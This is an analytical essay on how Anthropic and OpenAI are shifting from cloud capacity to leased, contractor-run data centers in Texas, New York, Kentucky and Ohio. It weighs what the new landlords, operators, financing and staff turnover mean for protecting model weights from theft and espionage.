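In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs computing clusters. Anthropic described the sites as custom built for its own work and expected them to open throughout 2026 and create about 800 permanent jobs.

Fluidstack leases land and power from companies that began as Bitcoin miners, which develop the land and construct the buildings. Fluidstack then appears to install and run the chips, networks and storage. Hut 8's site in Louisiana is a confirmed part of Anthropic's plans. TeraWulf's campus in New York and Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas are likely parts of the original program, judging by their locations and leases with Fluidstack.

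Many of the chips are TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, which Anthropic leases. According to Epoch AI, investors lent about $35 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. The chip company Broadcom would support much of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the buildings, and Google would step in if Fluidstack stopped paying rent.

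Google designs the chips, guarantees Fluidstack's rent and competes with Anthropic. If Fluidstack failed, Google might want to take over the lease it was paying for. Anthropic's contracts need to specify in advance who would run the machines if that happened.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, ahead of selling shares to the public. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing that the first data center under its own control began operating in 2026. It also named a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations services.

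The landlords' results give some hints about where that facility is:

- **New York:** TeraWulf's revenue from computing leases nearly doubled in the third quarter to $63 million, according to Griffin (2026), in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. More of its New York halls are therefore probably in use.
- **Texas:** Cipher received its first computing lease revenue in the same quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). But Cipher also leases a different Texas site to Amazon, which may account for the money.
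- **Louisiana:** Hut 8 (2026) was still moving its contracted projects toward delivery in November. Its plans put the first Louisiana hall in the second quarter of 2027.

TeraWulf has another tenant in New York, Core42, a subsidiary of G42, the Emirati company leading Stargate UAE. If Anthropic's chips are on the same campus as Core42, buildings used only by Anthropic would keep Core42's staff away from them, but the two tenants may still share a gate and a landlord.

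Anthropic has also started leasing directly from landlords. In July 2026 it leased TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years at a cost of $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). The campus will supply up to 401 megawatts, and its first phase should open in the second half of 2027. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Google guarantees these leases too. A direct lease lets Anthropic enforce its security terms directly against the landlord, which OpenAI usually can't do at Abilene.

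TeraWulf left its joint venture with Fluidstack at about the same time. Changes like this make vetting harder, because a tenant that has checked a site's owners may have to start again halfway through construction.

In August, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced a further partnership with Anthropic and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own the company.

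Unlike most investors in a data center, these investors will own the operating company. GIC, an arm of Singapore's government, will therefore own part of a firm whose staff may work close to Claude's weights. Singapore is a close US partner and GIC is unlikely to choose the technicians, but Anthropic still has good reason to ask for a contract that keeps the owners out of decisions about staff and access.

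### Whether the sites are Anthropic's own

In June 2026, Florida Statesman's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described a plan for Anthropic to lease and operate its own data centers. Four months later, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic calls the strategy "Anthropic Direct" and that it essentially means setting up its own data centers.

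The share filing describes a more modest arrangement, in which Anthropic leases the chips and puts them in dedicated facilities "operated on its behalf," as quoted by Global Data Center Hub. Its partners find the real estate and power, and manage the data centers after they open. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) points out that Anthropic will not own, build or fund the buildings at the Theseus sites.

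Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed leases that had not yet started worth about $321.4 billion, more than 600 times that amount.

Anthropic owns, or will own, some equipment. It took over orders for $3.4 billion of Caterpillar gas generators, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Owning generators helps protect a site against sabotage and power shortages, but it does little to protect model weights, which generators don't store.

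Anthropic has moved from renting clusters to leasing sites that contractors run. The sites are therefore its own only in the sense that they are dedicated to it and it has a say in their design.

Having a say in a data center's design could be valuable to a developer. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to most of the chips later. A developer following this strategy could include shielding in the building plans now and wait for accelerators with built-in protections. Anthropic has not said whether it is doing this.

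### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, is to give it about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity (OpenAI, 2026), more than six times what was planned for Abilene. The landlord is SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops energy projects and data centers. It says it will "build, own and operate" the data center under a 20-year lease (SB Energy, 2026).

*NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build and operate an AI facility at the site. Both accounts can be true if SB Energy runs the buildings and power while OpenAI installs and runs the computers. OpenAI would then take over much of what Oracle does at Abilene, including repairs, firmware, the control plane and drive disposal. That would be a bigger change in control than anything in Anthropic's program, but this division of work between SB Energy and OpenAI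 is an inference.

Nvidia has secured the land, power and building shell for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the remaining 3.75. OpenAI pays the rent, and Nvidia guarantees part of the lease and power payments. If OpenAI leaves and no tenant replaces it, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion, according to Deutscher. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

In return, the site is reserved for Nvidia's hardware, so OpenAI's security there will depend on Nvidia's chips for as long as that condition lasts. If another company produced an accelerator that protected model weights better, OpenAI would have to use it somewhere else. But the deal also gives OpenAI more bargaining power than most customers have to ask for new security features, because Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the campus to include about 1.5 million chips and bring in $150 billion to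 $200 billion.

Nvidia also argued that another customer could take over the capacity if OpenAI gave it up. That prospect reassures investors but creates a security problem, because a tenant that has run out of money may have to leave quickly. OpenAI's lease should give the company time to wipe or destroy its drives before anyone else enters, even if it has stopped paying.

Part of OpenAI's Ohio campus is on land that the US Energy Department controls at a former uranium plant, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The department's control of the land doesn't mean that its guards protect the data center.

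The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, but construction continues through 2032, so builders will work beside running machines for about four years. OpenAI expects 2,500 permanent jobs and 35,000 construction jobs, more than three times as many construction jobs as at Microsoft's Wisconsin site. If all the permanent workers needed the draft SL5 standard's strictest screening, which developers repeat every 13 months, OpenAI or SB Energy would have to complete about nine checks every working day.

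OpenAI can still set vetting rules before most of those people arrive. It also has to decide what to publish. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company promised to share construction plans before starting new data centers and to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials. It made an exception for "legitimate security information." Cable routes and alarm layouts should qualify, but someone who understands espionage needs to check the drawings before OpenAI publishes them.

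### A shift or an addition

Some accounts from 2026 describe OpenAI as moving back toward the cloud. The trade site Compute Forecast reported in *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped relying mainly on Stargate and was using more capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But Oracle runs Abilene, the first Stargate site, so using more of Oracle's capacity isn't necessarily a move away from Stargate. OpenAI had also signed the Ohio lease nine days before the article appeared.

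The cloud contracts are better evidence that OpenAI depends heavily on sites that other companies run. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a few days later it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. The Ohio campus won't supply any computing until 2028, so this dependence will last at least another year.

OpenAI has also lost many of the people who managed its sites. Malone, its head of data centers, had left by August 2026. Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, went to Meta with two colleagues, including Keith Heyde, whose team had visited Abilene regularly. In October, OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju in charge of computing and infrastructure, replacing Sachin Katti, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026).

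These departures don't show which way the strategy is moving. Katti had led a $30 billion project in Georgia, the first site OpenAI designed and led itself, and Ruddarraju used to run infrastructure at xAI, which operates its own clusters. But frequent turnover makes security harder to manage. A new manager may not know which exceptions a predecessor allowed a contractor, and a competitor now employs people who know OpenAI's sites well.

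Anthropic is also expanding both the data centers it rents and the computing it buys from other companies. Its rent under Anthropic Direct comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, which owns the chips. In April, it had committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter from Augment.

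Both developers are therefore adding sites while staying in the cloud. This could later become a shift away from the cloud, since Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its computing investments. Anthropic still has to protect its weights from dishonest staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it now has to consider staff at Fluidstack and SpaceX too.

Adding a better-controlled site makes a model more secure only if the developer keeps the model off its weaker sites. Anthropic has software that assigns each job to particular chips and clouds. Forlini describes it as a way to reduce costs and dependence on any one supplier. The same software could keep unreleased models at a few approved sites, but an attacker who took control of it might be able to send a valuable model to the least secure site.

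### Developers that already run their own sites

Google is the clearest example of a frontier developer that owns and runs its data centers. Its public security description lists biometric checks, metal detectors, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Google designs its own servers and a security chip, Titan, which helps check a machine's firmware at startup. It says it adds its own physical controls where it rents space in another company's building. These are Google's own claims, and they cover its infrastructure generally rather than the protection of Gemini's weights.

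Google's control of its own sites removes most outside operators, but its employees remain a risk. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about AI. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that manages its clusters. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Ding took documents, not model weights, but he got past the security of a company with far more experience running data centers than Anthropic or OpenAI.

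The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, also runs its own clusters. In 2024 it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a cluster of 100,000 chips. A company that controls the whole project can make decisions quickly, but a schedule like that leaves little time to search for hidden devices or vet construction crews.

In an August 2025 risk framework, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models, but it made no such claim about states. The claimed protection is close to RAND's SL3. Although xAI ran its own data centers, it had not claimed more protection than developers that rent theirs.

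SpaceX now supplies computing to Anthropic as well as to its own AI developers. Anthropic therefore uses machines owned by a competitor, the same problem it has with Google and Microsoft. If their deal puts both companies' work on the same campus, SpaceX's sites will also be less exclusive.

### What the companies want from the new sites

The best-documented reason for labs to take control of their data centers is to secure enough computing capacity. Anthropic wrote in its share filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. Signing leases before the buildings exist reserves capacity that a rival might otherwise take.

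Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and that they could "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements. The second concern is about the confidentiality of commercial information, not model weights. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, so the SpaceX deals weaken the case that independence from competitors is the main motive.

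Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from Direct, and in 2025 it emphasized how efficiently the custom sites would run its workloads.

Speed may have the largest effect on security. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its agility and ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. According to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Anthropic is pushing its partners to work faster because every server it plugs in sooner could be very profitable. Like the payment terms in New Mexico, that pressure leaves contractors less time for security checks.

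Anthropic did not list security among its reasons in its 2025 announcement. OpenAI emphasized jobs, energy costs and water when it announced the Ohio lease. Security may still have influenced these decisions, since companies have reasons not to discuss it publicly, but the announcements don't show that a developer chose these sites to protect its weights.

### Fewer outsiders or newer ones

Leaving a hyperscaler doesn't necessarily reduce the number of companies involved. At Project Rainier, Amazon designs the chips and servers and runs the machines. At a Fluidstack site in New York, one company would own the building, another would run the machines, and Google and Broadcom would supply the chips. Anthropic would replace one large partner with several, though two of them would have much less access than Amazon.

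The new operators have some advantages. Fluidstack, like Oracle, has no frontier model of its own and so has less use for stolen weights. Anthropic is an important enough customer to demand strict terms. The site may have its own control plane, as the classified clouds do. Anthropic could also hire the guards itself, which would satisfy RAND's SL3 rule on guards.

The main disadvantage is inexperience. Fluidstack closed its $830 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment, only in July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026). Several of the landlords come from Bitcoin mining, where the machines hold little that a foreign intelligence service would want to copy, and the main security task is to stop people from stealing or damaging equipment.

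Anthropic would also lose the AWS Nitro System's limits on operator access. At a new site, technicians or engineers may have ordinary administrator access unless someone builds a comparable system. Anthropic could run its own host software, but it would have to find and fix its flaws itself.

A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic's own supervision would have to achieve. Suppose an experienced provider has a 1 percent chance per year of letting a thief reach the weights, while a new landlord and a new operator each have a 2 percent chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is

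1 − 0.98² = 0.04,

or about 4 percent. These percentages are invented, but with them Anthropic's own guards, inspectors and software would have to stop three out of four of those failures just to match the experienced provider.

How much control Anthropic has over its leased sites depends on how many security staff it puts at each one and how much authority they have. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic mentioned 800 permanent jobs but did not say who would employ the workers. If Anthropic's own staff escort technicians, approve changes to the host software and can stop work in a data hall, a leased site could be safer than an ordinary cloud region. If they only read the contractor's reports, Anthropic will have taken on less experienced operators without gaining much control over them.
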